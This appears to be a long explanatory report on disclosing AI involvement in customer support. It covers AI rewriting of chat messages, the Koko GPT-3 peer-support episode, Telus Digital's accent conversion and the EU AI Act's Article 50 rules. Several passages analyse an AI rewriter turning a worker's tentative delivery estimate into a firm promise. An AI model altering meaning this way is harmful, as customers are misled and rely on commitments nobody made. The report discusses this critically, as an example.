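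None of these experiments used a support worker who typed a reply, had software fix the grammar and then approved the result. A fairer test of fluency correction would show customers both versions. If the only change was from "Your refund have arrived" to "Your refund has arrived", customers could confirm that the software had corrected only the grammar. They could also see if it had turned a guess into a promise.

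### Telling customers first, or letting them find out

Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when a third party exposes a person's AI use, for example with an AI detector, than when the person admits it. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being open about AI use may be the better policy.

Whether a company keeps more trust by telling customers depends on how likely they are to find out otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a notice lowers every customer's trust by 10 points, while discovery lowers it by 25 points for each customer who finds out. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as fewer than 40% of customers find out. The risk of discovery therefore gives a company that expects to keep its secret no reason to tell customers, so that risk cannot by itself justify disclosure.

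Support companies may be overconfident, however, that they can keep the rewriting secret. A chat desk has thousands of workers who could mention the software to a journalist or a friend. The model's output can also reveal the rewriting, for example when the customer receives "Here is a more professional version of your message" along with the message.

### What Koko told its users

Koko, a nonprofit mental health service, became the best-known example of this problem in January 2023. It lets people describe their troubles online and receive encouragement from other users, who are not therapists. On the chat platform Discord, it promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you", according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). In October 2022, Koko let some helpers use GPT-3 to draft their replies. The helpers were supposed to review each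 draft, and could edit it, send it as it was or reject it.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the test on Twitter on January 6. He said about 4,000 people had received support with GPT-3's help, across about 30,000 messages. He then wrote that the approach stopped working when people found out a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and later told them the truth.

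Morris then gave a different account. He told Vice that recipients knew from the start, because the messages carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot" and Koko had introduced the idea when they joined. He told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. In another tweet he said the feature was opt-in and everyone knew about it. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* points out that this seems to contradict his original statement. New Scientist updated its report, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include his clarification.

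The helpers saw a different notice. According to a *Nature* article by Graber-Stiehl (2023), the bot introduced each suggestion with "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond". The helpers did not know that the suggestions came from GPT-3.

Recipients therefore probably saw a label, although the evidence for this comes from Morris. It is less clear that they understood it. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* argues that the label did not tell people what Koko Bot was. Koko's users already dealt with a simple bot that asked them to choose a topic and passed their posts to others. Someone who read "in collaboration with Koko Bot" might have thought this familiar bot had delivered the message, when a language model might have written every word.

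### What Koko measured

Morris reported that Koko's recipients rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages humans wrote alone, and that response times halved to less than a minute. He gave a p-value below 0.001, which means a gap in ratings this large would rarely arise by chance, but he did not say how large the gap was. Helpers chose whether to accept the AI's help, so if more experienced helpers accepted it more often, their experience would explain some of the difference.

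Accounts of the numbers differ as well. According to *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy*, Koko offered GPT-3's help on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted it about half the time, which would make roughly 15,000 AI-assisted messages instead of 30,000. According to the same article, Morris also said that users stopped giving high ratings once they learned about the machine. That agrees with his first tweet, but it can't be right if the disappointed "people" were his own staff.

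Koko is poor evidence about disclosure whichever of Morris's accounts is true. If his later account is true, recipients rated messages with an AI label higher than messages without one, which would be the opposite of a disclosure penalty unless they overlooked the label or didn't understand it. In his first account the ratings fell, but he published no figures for how far.

The test is more informative about how AI help changes the writing. Morris told Gizmodo that the company ended it after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile". He told Vice that after reading enough of them, he could recognise those that helpers had barely edited. Alibaba's support workers also sent most of the suggestions they used without changing them. Customers who write to a company every week might notice the pattern, which someone who contacts it only once may never see.

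For a rough comparison, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports another peer-support study, in which Tim Althoff and colleagues found that nearly half of recipients preferred replies that supporters wrote with a chatbot's help to replies that people wrote alone. So the high ratings at Koko are believable, even though its test was not a careful experiment.

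### Why people objected

Many critics were angrier about the experiment than about the software. Koko did not seek approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research treats its subjects properly. The medical ethicist Art Caplan said that people with mental health problems need to give clear consent, and that an independent committee should check what Koko tells them. Koko says that most of its users are adolescents, which strengthens the objection. Morris replied that a university would have classed the test as exempt from such consent, that every user agrees to terms when joining, and that Koko collected no personal information.

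The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that nobody had tested ChatGPT, another OpenAI product, for health care and that it could give bad advice. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko had left that responsibility to its volunteers.

These objections don't all apply to a chat about a late parcel. The customer isn't usually vulnerable, and correcting a worker's grammar isn't testing a treatment. But support workers sometimes answer people in distress, such as a widow closing her husband's bank account. If she reads "I can't imagine how hard this must be", she may take some comfort in thinking that a person chose to write it. Morris aptly called simulated empathy "weird, empty" in his tweet.

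### What readers say they want

People who trust a text less after a disclosure may still want the disclosure. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, about two-thirds of participants preferred a detailed notice about AI use. Most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option of asking for details. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in the news.

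People can reasonably want information that might lower their trust, just as someone buying a used car wants to know about its accidents. But the people in the news study were newspaper readers, and a customer trying to cancel a subscription in a small chat window may have less patience for a paragraph about software. A support desk could put "AI helps with the wording of our messages" at the top of the chat and let customers click to see the original draft, which would suit both groups in the study.

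### Reading the penalty correctly

The 16–20% losses of trust have at least two possible explanations, and neither gives a company a strong reason not to tell customers about AI help.

Knowing that AI rewrites a worker's messages may matter to customers. Someone who reads "we will refund you in full" and then learns that software rewrites the messages can reasonably be less certain of the refund, because the worker might have typed "we should be able to refund you." In that case, the notice corrects excessive trust. A company that leaves it out keeps trust that depends on the customer not knowing how the message was made. Whether that wrongs the customer is an ethical question, but a drop in trust after disclosure would be evidence that a company that doesn't disclose is withholding information customers would use.

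Customers may instead misunderstand the label. "AI-assisted" could make them think that they are talking to a chatbot, or that the worker didn't bother to read their question. They would then trust the message less because of a false belief. A clearer label, such as "Maria wrote this message, and software corrected the grammar," would fix this. Schilke and Reimann found that similar wording did not remove the trust penalty, which counts against this explanation, though their readers may not have believed the wording.

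The best argument for not telling customers is that every short label might mislead more of them than it informs. They might then be better off without one, especially when the software only fixes spelling. A company making this argument should have to show that it tried other labels. For instance, it could show some customers a plain AI notice, some an exact description of what the software did, and some the worker's draft beside the final message. It could then ask them all what they thought the software had done and how much they trusted the worker. If the customers who understood correctly trusted the worker as much as those who saw no notice, the plain label was the problem. If they still trusted the worker less, the rewriting itself matters to them, however gently the label describes it.

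## Telus and the altering of call-centre accents in Canada

In 2026, Canadians publicly debated whether companies should tell customers when AI alters how a support worker sounds. Telus Digital, a subsidiary of the Canadian phone company Telus, uses accent conversion, software that changes a speaker's accent during a live call. Unions told a parliamentary committee that a large phone company was deceiving Canadians with such software, and the press soon identified the company as Telus. It is still uncertain whether any Telus customer in Canada has heard a converted voice.

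### How accent conversion works

In Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, Shawn Zhang, a co-founder of the Californian vendor Sanas, explains how his company's version works. The software analyses speech as phonemes, the smallest units of sound, and changes their pronunciation. For example, many Indian speakers curl the tongue back for the t's in "ticket", and the software could substitute a typical American t. It doesn't change the words, and it tries to keep the pitch and other qualities that make a voice recognisable. Zhang says this takes 200 milliseconds in almost all installations. The program runs on the worker's laptop, so Sanas receives no audio.

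Tomato.ai, which supplies Telus Digital, runs its model in the cloud rather than on the worker's computer. The software therefore works on cheap computers, but the worker's side of the call passes through another company's system. Telus Digital's *How AI-powered speech enhancement is transforming global contact centers* describes how the model turns the worker's speech into numbers that represent both the words and the voice, changes only those related to pronunciation, and turns the result back into sound. The model also removes background noise. Telus Digital says the software preserves "voice identity", meaning that workers still sound like themselves, though listeners may no longer be able to tell where they grew up.

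Other companies sold and used accent conversion before the Canadian dispute. Teleperformance, the outsourcing company where Kartikeya Kumar worked, has a partnership with Sanas that involves a $13 million investment, according to CXM. Teleperformance's clients include Apple, Samsung and TikTok, though that doesn't show that Apple's callers hear converted voices. Krisp, another vendor, has added a British accent for companies with customers in the United Kingdom. Krisp's chief executive says in Speech Technology's *Krisp Launches Accent Conversion with British English Output* that the industry lacked "a way to align how agents sound with the customers they serve". Most people in Britain can follow an American accent, so the British setting is probably meant partly to make workers sound local, which makes it the spoken equivalent of locale adjustment.

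The vendors offer little evidence that the software improves calls. Zhang says that Sanas's clients report shorter calls and more satisfied customers, and that sceptical workers tend to change their minds, but he gives no figures. Telus Digital illustrates the benefits with an imaginary customer asking about a delivery. In the first version, her call goes badly because the call centre is noisy and the connection is poor. In the second, software removes the noise and makes each word clearer. Telus Digital never mentions the worker's accent in this story, and removing the noise could explain the whole improvement.

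### The unions' evidence

Telus Digital made its partnership with Tomato.ai public, describing the software on its website in June 2025, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. The page advertised to companies that might hire Telus Digital, and people phoning about a bill were unlikely to read it. Telus Digital told those companies that the software would give them a wider choice of "cost-effective locations".

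Canadian phone workers had reason to worry about those locations. On February 11, 2026, three unions announced the Canadian Telecommunications Workers Alliance at a press conference in Ottawa, according to The Wire Report's *Unions flesh out details of Canadian Telecom Workers Alliance* (2026). The unions were Unifor, the United Steelworkers and the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), which together represent about 32,000 workers in the industry. That month the alliance published *We need your help to stop the offshoring of Canadian jobs* (2026), a campaign paper about jobs, privacy and foreign control of phone networks. It has a short passage on AI but does not mention accents.

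The alliance raised accents on April 30 at a House of Commons committee studying AI. Roch Leblanc, Unifor's telecommunications director, said the alliance knew of at least one of the "big three" phone companies (Bell, Rogers and Telus) that used AI "to mask the accents of offshore agents" (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He did not say which company he meant. As evidence, he said overseas workers had demonstrated the software to union members during calls between colleagues, but he did not describe a call with a customer.

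Leblanc asked for a ban on using AI to deceive Canadians in any way. He also said that Canadians should know when companies use AI, and should have the right to talk to a human based in Canada. According to Canadian HR Reporter, he also wanted companies to tell customers when they had moved the work abroad. A right to talk to someone in Canada would mainly help callers who already suspect that they have reached someone elsewhere.

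### What the press reported in May

The Globe and Mail then reported that Telus Digital was using Tomato.ai's software. Michael Phillips, president of a United Steelworkers local, told the newspaper what a Telus employee had told him about speaking to a worker overseas. According to MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers*, the worker was "laughing about it, turning the accent masker on and off" to reveal and hide a Filipino accent.

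Websites that summarised the Globe's report disagreed about whether Telus Digital used the software with customers or only internally. MobileSyrup said this was unclear. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* (2026) said that the company was changing how offshore workers sounded "to Canadian customers". An AI-generated entry in a public database, OECD's *AI Accent Masking in Canadian Call Centres Sparks Transparency and Labor Concerns*, says only that the software was "possibly" used with customers, but still classifies the case as an incident that harmed people.

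Telus could have cleared this up but did not respond to the Globe or Global News. It had not immediately responded to The Logic, a business news site, when the site reported the dispute on May 6 in *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer-service outsourcing, unions allege* (Reevely, 2026).

Rogers and Bell told the Globe that they did not use accent-altering software and had no plans to. But Corey Mandryk of the United Steelworkers had told the committee that some of Rogers' work had moved to India. He said Rogers transferred about 400 workers to Ericsson, a supplier of network equipment, which months later told some of them to train workers in India to do their jobs. He also said the control centre for Rogers' mobile network is now in Noida, near Delhi.

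### Did Canadian customers hear converted voices?

Richard Gilhooley, Telus Digital's director of communications, eventually confirmed in a statement to Canadian HR Reporter that the company uses accent-softening technology. He said it was not using the tool at the time in interactions with Telus subscribers in Canada, although it was using other AI tools, such as noise cancellation.

Gilhooley's denial is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only current use, so Telus subscribers might have heard converted voices earlier. Telus Digital also runs call centres for other companies, and he did not say whether those companies' Canadian customers hear the software. He did say that customers spend less time on calls when they and the workers understand each other the first time. He also said that many workers credited the technology with better customer interactions, so customers of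 at least one company have presumably heard it.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Telus Digital uses accent conversion | Its own web page and Gilhooley's statement | Established |
| Overseas workers demonstrated it to Canadian colleagues | Accounts passed on by Leblanc and Phillips | Alleged, though plausible |
| Telus subscribers in Canada hear it now | Some press reports | Telus Digital denies it |
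| Telus subscribers in Canada heard it in the past | No direct account from a customer or worker | Unknown |
| Canadian customers of Telus Digital's other clients hear it | No direct account from a customer or worker | Unknown |
| The purpose is to hide offshoring | The unions' interpretation | Disputed; Telus Digital says the purpose is clarity |

### What has happened since

Gilhooley also promised "clearer disclosure messaging" about AI in customer calls, including tools that improve "voice clarity and transmission quality". Telus Digital could keep that promise with a recording that says "We use AI to improve the quality of this call," which most callers would take to mean less background noise. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, suggested to Canadian HR Reporter that companies say "This conversation has been subject to voice processing".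 That is also rather vague, and "Software is changing this person's accent" would be clearer, but companies might be embarrassed to say it.

When the federal government launched its national AI strategy on June 4, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised better AI transparency. In July, the Government of Canada (2026) opened a public consultation on the subject. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said Canadians need to know "when content has been generated or altered by AI". The consultation doesn't require Telus Digital to disclose anything, but a law based on Solomon's words could cover an altered voice and perhaps a rewritten chat message too.

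In a separate consultation that began on June 11, the telecommunications regulator (CRTC, 2026) asked whether telemarketers using chatbots or artificial voices should have to tell people that they are not speaking to a live person. Such a rule would not apply to the Telus case, because a subscriber who phones for help has not received an unsolicited call, and the worker is a live person even if software changes their accent. The CRTC's existing rules also let telemarketers use invented names, which can protect their privacy. The CRTC asked whether to allow this only when the telemarketing company can identify the person behind the name. The same approach to accents could let workers protect themselves from callers while the company remains accountable for what they say.

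The House of Commons committee held its last meeting on AI on June 16, and Giuliani (2026) wrote that its report was expected in the fall. The unions had asked for a permanent working group of employers, unions and civil society, according to Unifor's *CTWA calls for federal leadership on use of AI*. The government instead created a narrower advisory council on AI and labour. CUPE (2026) lists the council's members as 12 unions, two ministers and a senator, with no employers. At the first meeting, CUPE asked for limits on the surveillance of workers and said employers must notify and consult unions before introducing AI. A right to consultation could give Canadian workers some say over accent conversion, but it would not necessarily protect workers in Manila.

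### The unions' case

The unions' main argument is that a caller who hears a North American accent will assume the worker is in Canada. In rdnewsNOW's *Telecom workers call for restrictions over use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Canadian Press report, Leblanc says accent conversion could "mislead Canadians", who would not know that the jobs had gone abroad. A customer who would have switched companies over offshoring then has no reason to. Renee Sieber, an associate professor at McGill University, similarly told Global News that the technology is "a kind of deception" that could be stealing Canadian jobs.

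An accent is weak evidence of where someone is. Many people in Toronto and Vancouver have Filipino or Indian accents, and callers who treat those accents as a sign of offshore support will misjudge them. If customers are entitled to know which country the worker is in, the company can tell them directly, which would inform them better than an accent does and wouldn't require workers to sound foreign. But telling them would also expose offshore workers to callers who blame them for lost jobs, as workers in Indian call centres found.

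The alliance's job figures do not show how much harm accent conversion has done. Leblanc told the committee that automation and offshoring had eliminated more than 20,000 jobs over 10 to 15 years. At the same hearing, his colleague Nathalie Blais put the loss at 15,000 to 20,000. Neither separated offshoring from automation, and much of the loss happened before Telus Digital announced its partnership with Tomato.ai. Future job losses are a more plausible worry, because Telus Digital advertises the software as a way to use cheaper locations. The alliance represents Canadian workers, who would gain if calls returned to Canada. Overseas workers, who did not testify for the alliance, might then lose their jobs.

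### Telus Digital's case

Telus Digital says it wants customers and workers to understand each other the first time. Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, sympathised with frustrated callers but asked Global News whether companies would also alter an Australian or British accent. If not, she said, the practice "sounds rather discriminatory". Telus Digital could answer by showing that callers misunderstand the accents it converts more often than those it leaves alone. It would need to test noise removal separately because, as Zhou Koval points out, people often blame an accent when the problem is a bad line.

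The company also says the software protects workers from harassment, according to iPhone in Canada. Several readers' comments under that article abuse Indians in crude terms, which makes the claim easy to believe. Anonymous commenters don't represent Telus's customers, but even a few such callers could ruin a worker's day. Zhang says the idea for Sanas came from a friend in a call centre whose ratings and pay fell after customers complained about his accent.

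Part of this protection depends on the customer being wrong about the worker's background. If a caller is shouting because he can't understand the worker, clearer speech may calm him, and that isn't deceptive. But a caller who hates Filipinos may calm down only because he thinks he is speaking to a Canadian. It seems harsh to say that a worker owes such a caller the truth about their background, but a company could protect workers in other ways, such as letting them end abusive calls, without changing what every polite customer hears.

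Zhang compares accent conversion to noise cancellation, which nobody regards as hiding a noisy room. The comparison supports his point about clarity, but an accent, unlike background noise, is part of the person speaking. Zhou Koval says some workers see their accent as part of their heritage, while others feel anxious about it and would gain confidence from the software. She thinks each worker should choose. Zhang also favours letting workers opt out, but he admits that some of Sanas's clients prefer using the software for everyone. Telus Digital's statement that many workers like the results leaves open whether those who dislike them can switch the software off.

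### The linguists' objection

In *Accentism for profit?*, Molly Babel and Amanda Cardoso, linguists at the University of British Columbia, argue that altering call-centre workers' accents discriminates against the workers and is a "morally dubious misrepresentation of identity" to customers. They ask readers to imagine glasses that change everyone's skin tone. Such glasses might prevent some racist behaviour, but most people would find it insulting if an employer made customers wear them before meeting its staff.

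They also dispute that stronger accents are necessarily harder to understand. Research has long found that listeners' ratings of an accent's strength are a poor guide to how well they understand it. Workers in India or the Philippines may have spoken English since childhood, in a different variety from the Canadian one. Listeners also get better at understanding unfamiliar accents with practice, and software that hides those accents takes away a chance to practise.

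Babel and Cardoso's argument about practice is less convincing for support calls. They accept that people find familiar accents easier to follow. Someone who phones Telus once a year about a broken router won't get much practice from that call, and the worker has to deal with the misunderstandings in the meantime. It seems unfair to ask workers to educate the public when doing so lowers their own ratings. The argument that the software discriminates against workers is also weaker when a worker freely chooses to use it, though a worker whose bonus depends on short calls may not feel free to refuse.

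Babel and Cardoso also point out that call-centre workers have noticed customers becoming abusive when an accent seems fake because the words don't match it. Accent conversion could cause this mismatch because it changes the accent but not the words. A caller who hears "kindly do the needful" in a Midwestern accent might suspect a trick or think the worker is a machine, and respond with the abuse that Telus Digital hopes to prevent.

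### How far the comparison with chat holds

Much of the Canadian argument also applies to rewritten chat. Adapting a worker's English to the customer's region can hide offshoring, just as changing an accent can. Grossman's question applies to text too, because a company that replaces Philippine phrases but leaves Australian ones alone is probably trying to do more than make messages clear.

But people hear a voice as part of the speaker, whereas they expect text to be edited by others. Secretaries corrected letters long before spell-check, and few readers felt deceived about who had written them. Babel and Cardoso's comparison with skin colour therefore fits an accent much better than a misspelled "delivery". Regional vocabulary falls in between, because a worker may be as attached to a phrase as to an accent, but can change it from one message to the next.

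Customers have a stronger practical reason to want to know about rewritten text than about altered accents, because AI rewriting can turn a worker's prediction into a promise. Accent conversion leaves the worker's words unchanged, if it works as vendors describe.

Workers can also have more control in a chat than on a call. Accent software has a fifth of a second to convert each sound, so workers can't approve each change, and their only real choice is whether to switch the software on. In a chat, a worker who reviews the AI's rewrite before sending it can accept a corrected verb, keep "have a blessed day" and reject a promise the AI added, all in the same message.

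The unions had evidence for their complaint because anyone can hear the difference when accent conversion is switched on and off. A customer in a chat sees only the finished message. To show a Canadian colleague how the rewriting works, a support worker in Manila would have to send both the draft and the rewrite, and an automatic rewriter might correct the draft before it arrives.

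## The European Union's AI transparency rules

The European Union's AI transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, while Canada was still consulting on AI transparency. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark text, images and sound that AI has produced or altered. Neither duty helps customers much when AI rewrites a support worker's chat messages. The first doesn't apply when the worker properly reviews and sends the message, and the second doesn't cover most chat messages because they are too short.

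The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the Union's executive body, interprets the article. The Commission published them on July 20, 13 days before the rules took effect. They aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, but companies and national authorities will probably rely on them until it does.

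Article 50 imposes four duties, some on the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name (the provider) and others on the company that uses the system (the deployer).

| Part | Who has the duty | What they must do | Does it cover rewritten chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Make sure people know they are interacting with AI | Not if a worker properly reviews and sends each message; otherwise unclear |
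| 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-generated or altered content so that software can detect it | Depends on how much the rewrite changes and how long it is |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people about systems that read emotions from, or sort people by, biometric data such as faces | No |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deep fakes and some published text | No, though it may cover altered voices |

### Is the customer interacting with AI?

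Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people, such as customer-support chatbots. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and the European Commission limits that exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify for the exception if customers might mistake its replies for a person's.

Point 30 of the guidelines excludes indirect interaction, and its first example is customer service representatives who use AI tools "to help them communicate". The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says an interaction is direct when the AI communicates with the person without a human intermediary.

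Even with this exclusion, when a service mixes AI-generated responses with human work, the customer must be able to tell which responses came from the AI, unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". A company can't avoid this duty just by giving someone the chance to step in. *Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, likewise warns that human review of an AI agent's output doesn't by itself remove the duty.

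Suppose the worker in Pune from the earlier example is writing to a customer in Dublin instead of Leeds, which is outside the Union. If the worker types a draft, reads the model's version and clicks to send it, nobody has to tell the customer about the AI. The same is true if the model wrote the whole message as a suggested reply and the worker properly reviewed it. The exclusion therefore depends on who approves the message, whereas people in experiments also cared how much of it the AI had written.

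Automatic rewriting is harder to classify. The European Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what a person says or does. A rewriting tool gets its text from the worker and doesn't answer the customer. The Commission also says that Article 50(1) doesn't cover automated translation or text auto-completion, even though an automatic translator can send sentences the worker can't read.

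The same guidelines also support the opposite conclusion. They treat AI output as indirect when another person passes it on, but with automatic rewriting the software delivers the final wording itself. Nobody has reviewed that wording, so if a rewritten message counts as an AI-generated response, the company can't use the exception for reviewed responses.

The first reading seems better for software that only corrects grammar, because the worker still decides what to tell the customer. It becomes less convincing as the software adds more. If a worker types "yes, Tuesday" and the software sends three friendly sentences about the delivery, the AI has written most of the response, and a court could reasonably require disclosure.

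The notice that Article 50(1) requires would also be unsuitable for a rewriting tool. It has to tell people that the other party isn't human, and the Commission's sample wording is "You are interacting with an AI system". A customer who read that above a chat with a worker in Pune would wrongly conclude that no person was there. An accurate notice would be "A person is writing to you, and software rewrites the messages", but Article 50(1) wasn't designed to require that kind of notice.

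When a chatbot starts the conversation and a worker takes over, the customer needs a notice about the chatbot by the time the chat begins. The Commission doesn't accept a line in the terms and conditions, or a general statement that "Services on this website use AI", as notice.

### What counts as proper review

The guidelines don't define "properly reviewed" for customer chats, but they do define human review for certain published texts. Under Article 50(4), those texts don't need an AI label if a person has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text deliberately and at least check the facts. A grammar check or a cursory approval isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off, the text loses its exemption.

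By that standard, a worker who compares the delivery date in the rewrite with the date in the order system has reviewed the message, but one who approves it without reading it has not. Alibaba's support workers usually sent AI suggestions unedited. Some of them presumably read the suggestions first, but a regulator would have reason to ask whether they had reviewed them. Automatic rewriting would fail this standard whenever it changed the substance of a message, because the software acts after the worker has finished.

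A regulator might accept a lighter check for a message about a parcel than for a newspaper article. Even a lighter check would be awkward to enforce, because Article 50(1) puts the duty on the company that makes the tool, while the reviewers work for someone else. A vendor in California can't see whether workers in Pune read the messages before sending them. It can make careful review more likely by highlighting each changed word and requiring a click, but it can't control how many chats a manager assigns to each worker.

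Few critics seem to have objected to the exclusion itself. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer, Rauer, who welcomed the Commission's guidance as immediately relevant to customer-support chatbots but thought it was of limited practical use to non-specialists.

However, there is a reasonable objection based on the purpose of Article 50(1), which the European Commission says is to help people make informed decisions and avoid trusting AI output too much. In version C of the message from Pune, the model changed "it should arrive by Tuesday" to "it will arrive on Tuesday". The customer trusts that promise too much even if a hurried worker clicked to approve it.

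The best defence of the exclusion is that a worker who reviews a rewrite takes responsibility for its words. If every AI-assisted message carried a notice, customers would also soon stop noticing it, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness". This defence is sound when workers have time to read the rewrites, but the exclusion sets no clear standard for how much time they need.

### How much may a rewriter change?

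Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the output of generative systems so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or altered. This duty applies whether or not the customer interacts with AI. It also covers text that mixes human and AI writing, so the worker's draft doesn't exempt the final message.

Two exceptions matter for rewriting. The first covers tools that assist with standard editing, which the European Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new, for instance by fixing grammar or improving readability. The second covers tools that don't substantially alter the text they receive or its meaning. Grammar correction, spell-checking and minor polishing are therefore exempt. Summaries must be marked, and so must rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

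Leaving aside the question of length, the four versions of the message from Pune would probably come out like this:

| Version | What the model changed | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Joined two sentences with "and" | No |
| B | Replaced "revert", "prepone" and other Indian English with British English | Probably not |
| C | Made the changes in B, and turned a prediction into a promise | Probably |
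| D | Made the changes in B, and added remarks about the bank holiday and the weather | Almost certainly |

Version A is ordinary grammar correction. Version D adds two sentences that the worker never wrote, and standard editing doesn't include new content.

Version B is less certain because the Commission's definition of standard editing excludes material changes that affect "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style might be enough to require a mark. The setting is meant to make messages sound British, which is arguably a change of style. But the change in version B is small, and the Commission also allows edits that bring a text into line with the customs of an industry. Many support desks have a house style, and a human editor would make changes like replacing "kindly revert" with "please reply" to fit it. A tool that rewrote everything in a chatty Irish voice would be much harder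 to defend as standard editing.

The uncertainty about version C comes from a different phrase. The Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark joins style, structure *and* meaning. If all three had to change, version C would not need a mark, because its style and structure are much the same as version B's. This can't be the best reading, because the second exception covers only tools that leave the meaning substantially intact. Whether a change is substantial depends on the case. A provider could point out that version C differs from version B by only two words, but a customer who took Tuesday off work to wait for the parcel would think those words important.

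The duty to mark version C is hard to carry out because version C is also a mistake. The Commission exempts minor edits even when the same tool also makes major ones, so a provider that wants to mark only the major ones has to tell them apart message by message. Kaliutau's AI judges often missed changes of this kind when the rest of a passage had been reworded. If a provider's software can reliably detect version C, it should stop the message or warn the worker, since marking a false promise doesn't help anyone. If it can't, the provider has to mark every rewrite or accept that some that need marking will go out unmarked.

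### Why translation gets easier treatment

The European Commission also lists AI translation among the exempt forms of editing. If a worker in Manila types a message in Tagalog and a model translates it into English, the message needs no mark. A message typed in Philippine English may need one if a model thoroughly restyles it for Irish customers, even though more of the worker's own words remain.

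One explanation is that a translator tries to keep the meaning and change only the language, while someone who restyles a text may be trying to change its effect. Translation also helps people who otherwise couldn't communicate. But a good locale adjustment also tries to keep the meaning, and translations can fail to keep it, as the misread Chinese emails in Lim and colleagues' experiment showed.

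The guidelines also don't settle whether moving a message between two varieties of one language counts as translation under the exemption. It may count as restyling instead, so recognising Indian English as a variety of its own, rather than a separate language, could be a disadvantage under Article 50(2). A vendor could argue that replacing "prepone" with "bring forward" amounts to translation, just as moving a message between two languages does.

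A less honest vendor might have its model translate a draft into Tagalog and back into English, then call the result a translation. It would be a paraphrase, and a regulator would presumably treat it as one.

The Commission is stricter about translation under Article 50(4). It gives a human-reviewed translation of a newspaper article as an example of text that needs no label, which implies that an unreviewed translation would need one. A more consistent rule for support chats would treat translation and rewriting alike, based on whether the customer's version makes the same claims, requests and promises as the worker's.

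### Can a chat message carry a mark?

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which is voluntary, sets out the technical details. Providers who sign it normally have to mark content with both digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside its content, and a watermark that people can't perceive. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The model uses some words slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a detector given the pattern can check for it.

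A chat message has no file to hold metadata, so the Code requires only the watermark, and it exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 150 English words. Version D, the longest of the four, has 31 words, so none of them would need a watermark, including the version that makes a false promise and the one that implies the worker is in Ireland.

The 200-token limit has a technical basis, since a detector needs many word choices to distinguish a pattern from chance, and a rewriter that keeps most of the worker's sentence makes very few. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati dallintelligenza* (2025), the first draft of the Code, had left open how to treat very short texts because marking them could badly damage their quality. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the limit to fall as watermarking improves.

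A support email that explains a refund in five paragraphs could easily pass 200 tokens and would need a watermark if the model had changed more than the exceptions allow. The requirement is less clear for a 40-minute chat, where a worker may send thousands of words in short messages, because the Code's definition of very short text doesn't settle whether to count each message separately.

Even when a watermark works, customers learn nothing from it unless they check for it. A customer would have to suspect that AI was involved, work out which company's model had produced the text and paste the message into that company's detector. By February 2, 2027, providers who sign the Code must make the right detector easier to find. But because text watermarks are unreliable, providers may limit their detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, which might leave ordinary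 customers unable to check.

A positive result wouldn't be very informative either. It would indicate that a model had produced or altered the text, but not what the model had changed, such as the worker's "should" to "will". A saved copy of the draft beside the final message would show the changes, but the Code doesn't require one. Providers can choose to keep logs in addition to the watermark, but those logs may hold only the model's output, not the worker's draft.

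According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had signed the Code by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but providers who don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way. A vendor whose rewriter runs on a signatory's model may be able to use that model's built-in watermark. A contractor that trains its own small language model would have to add a watermark itself.

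The Code also comes with a free "AI" icon that anyone may use. It is intended for deep fakes and published text, but a support company could put it beside rewritten messages. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that in user tests across several member countries, people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified". That word would be especially useful in a chat, where "AI" alone might make customers think they are talking to a chatbot.

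### Altered voices

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The definition doesn't include text, which has a separate rule. That rule covers only text that companies publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, and the European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published, even when it is professional.

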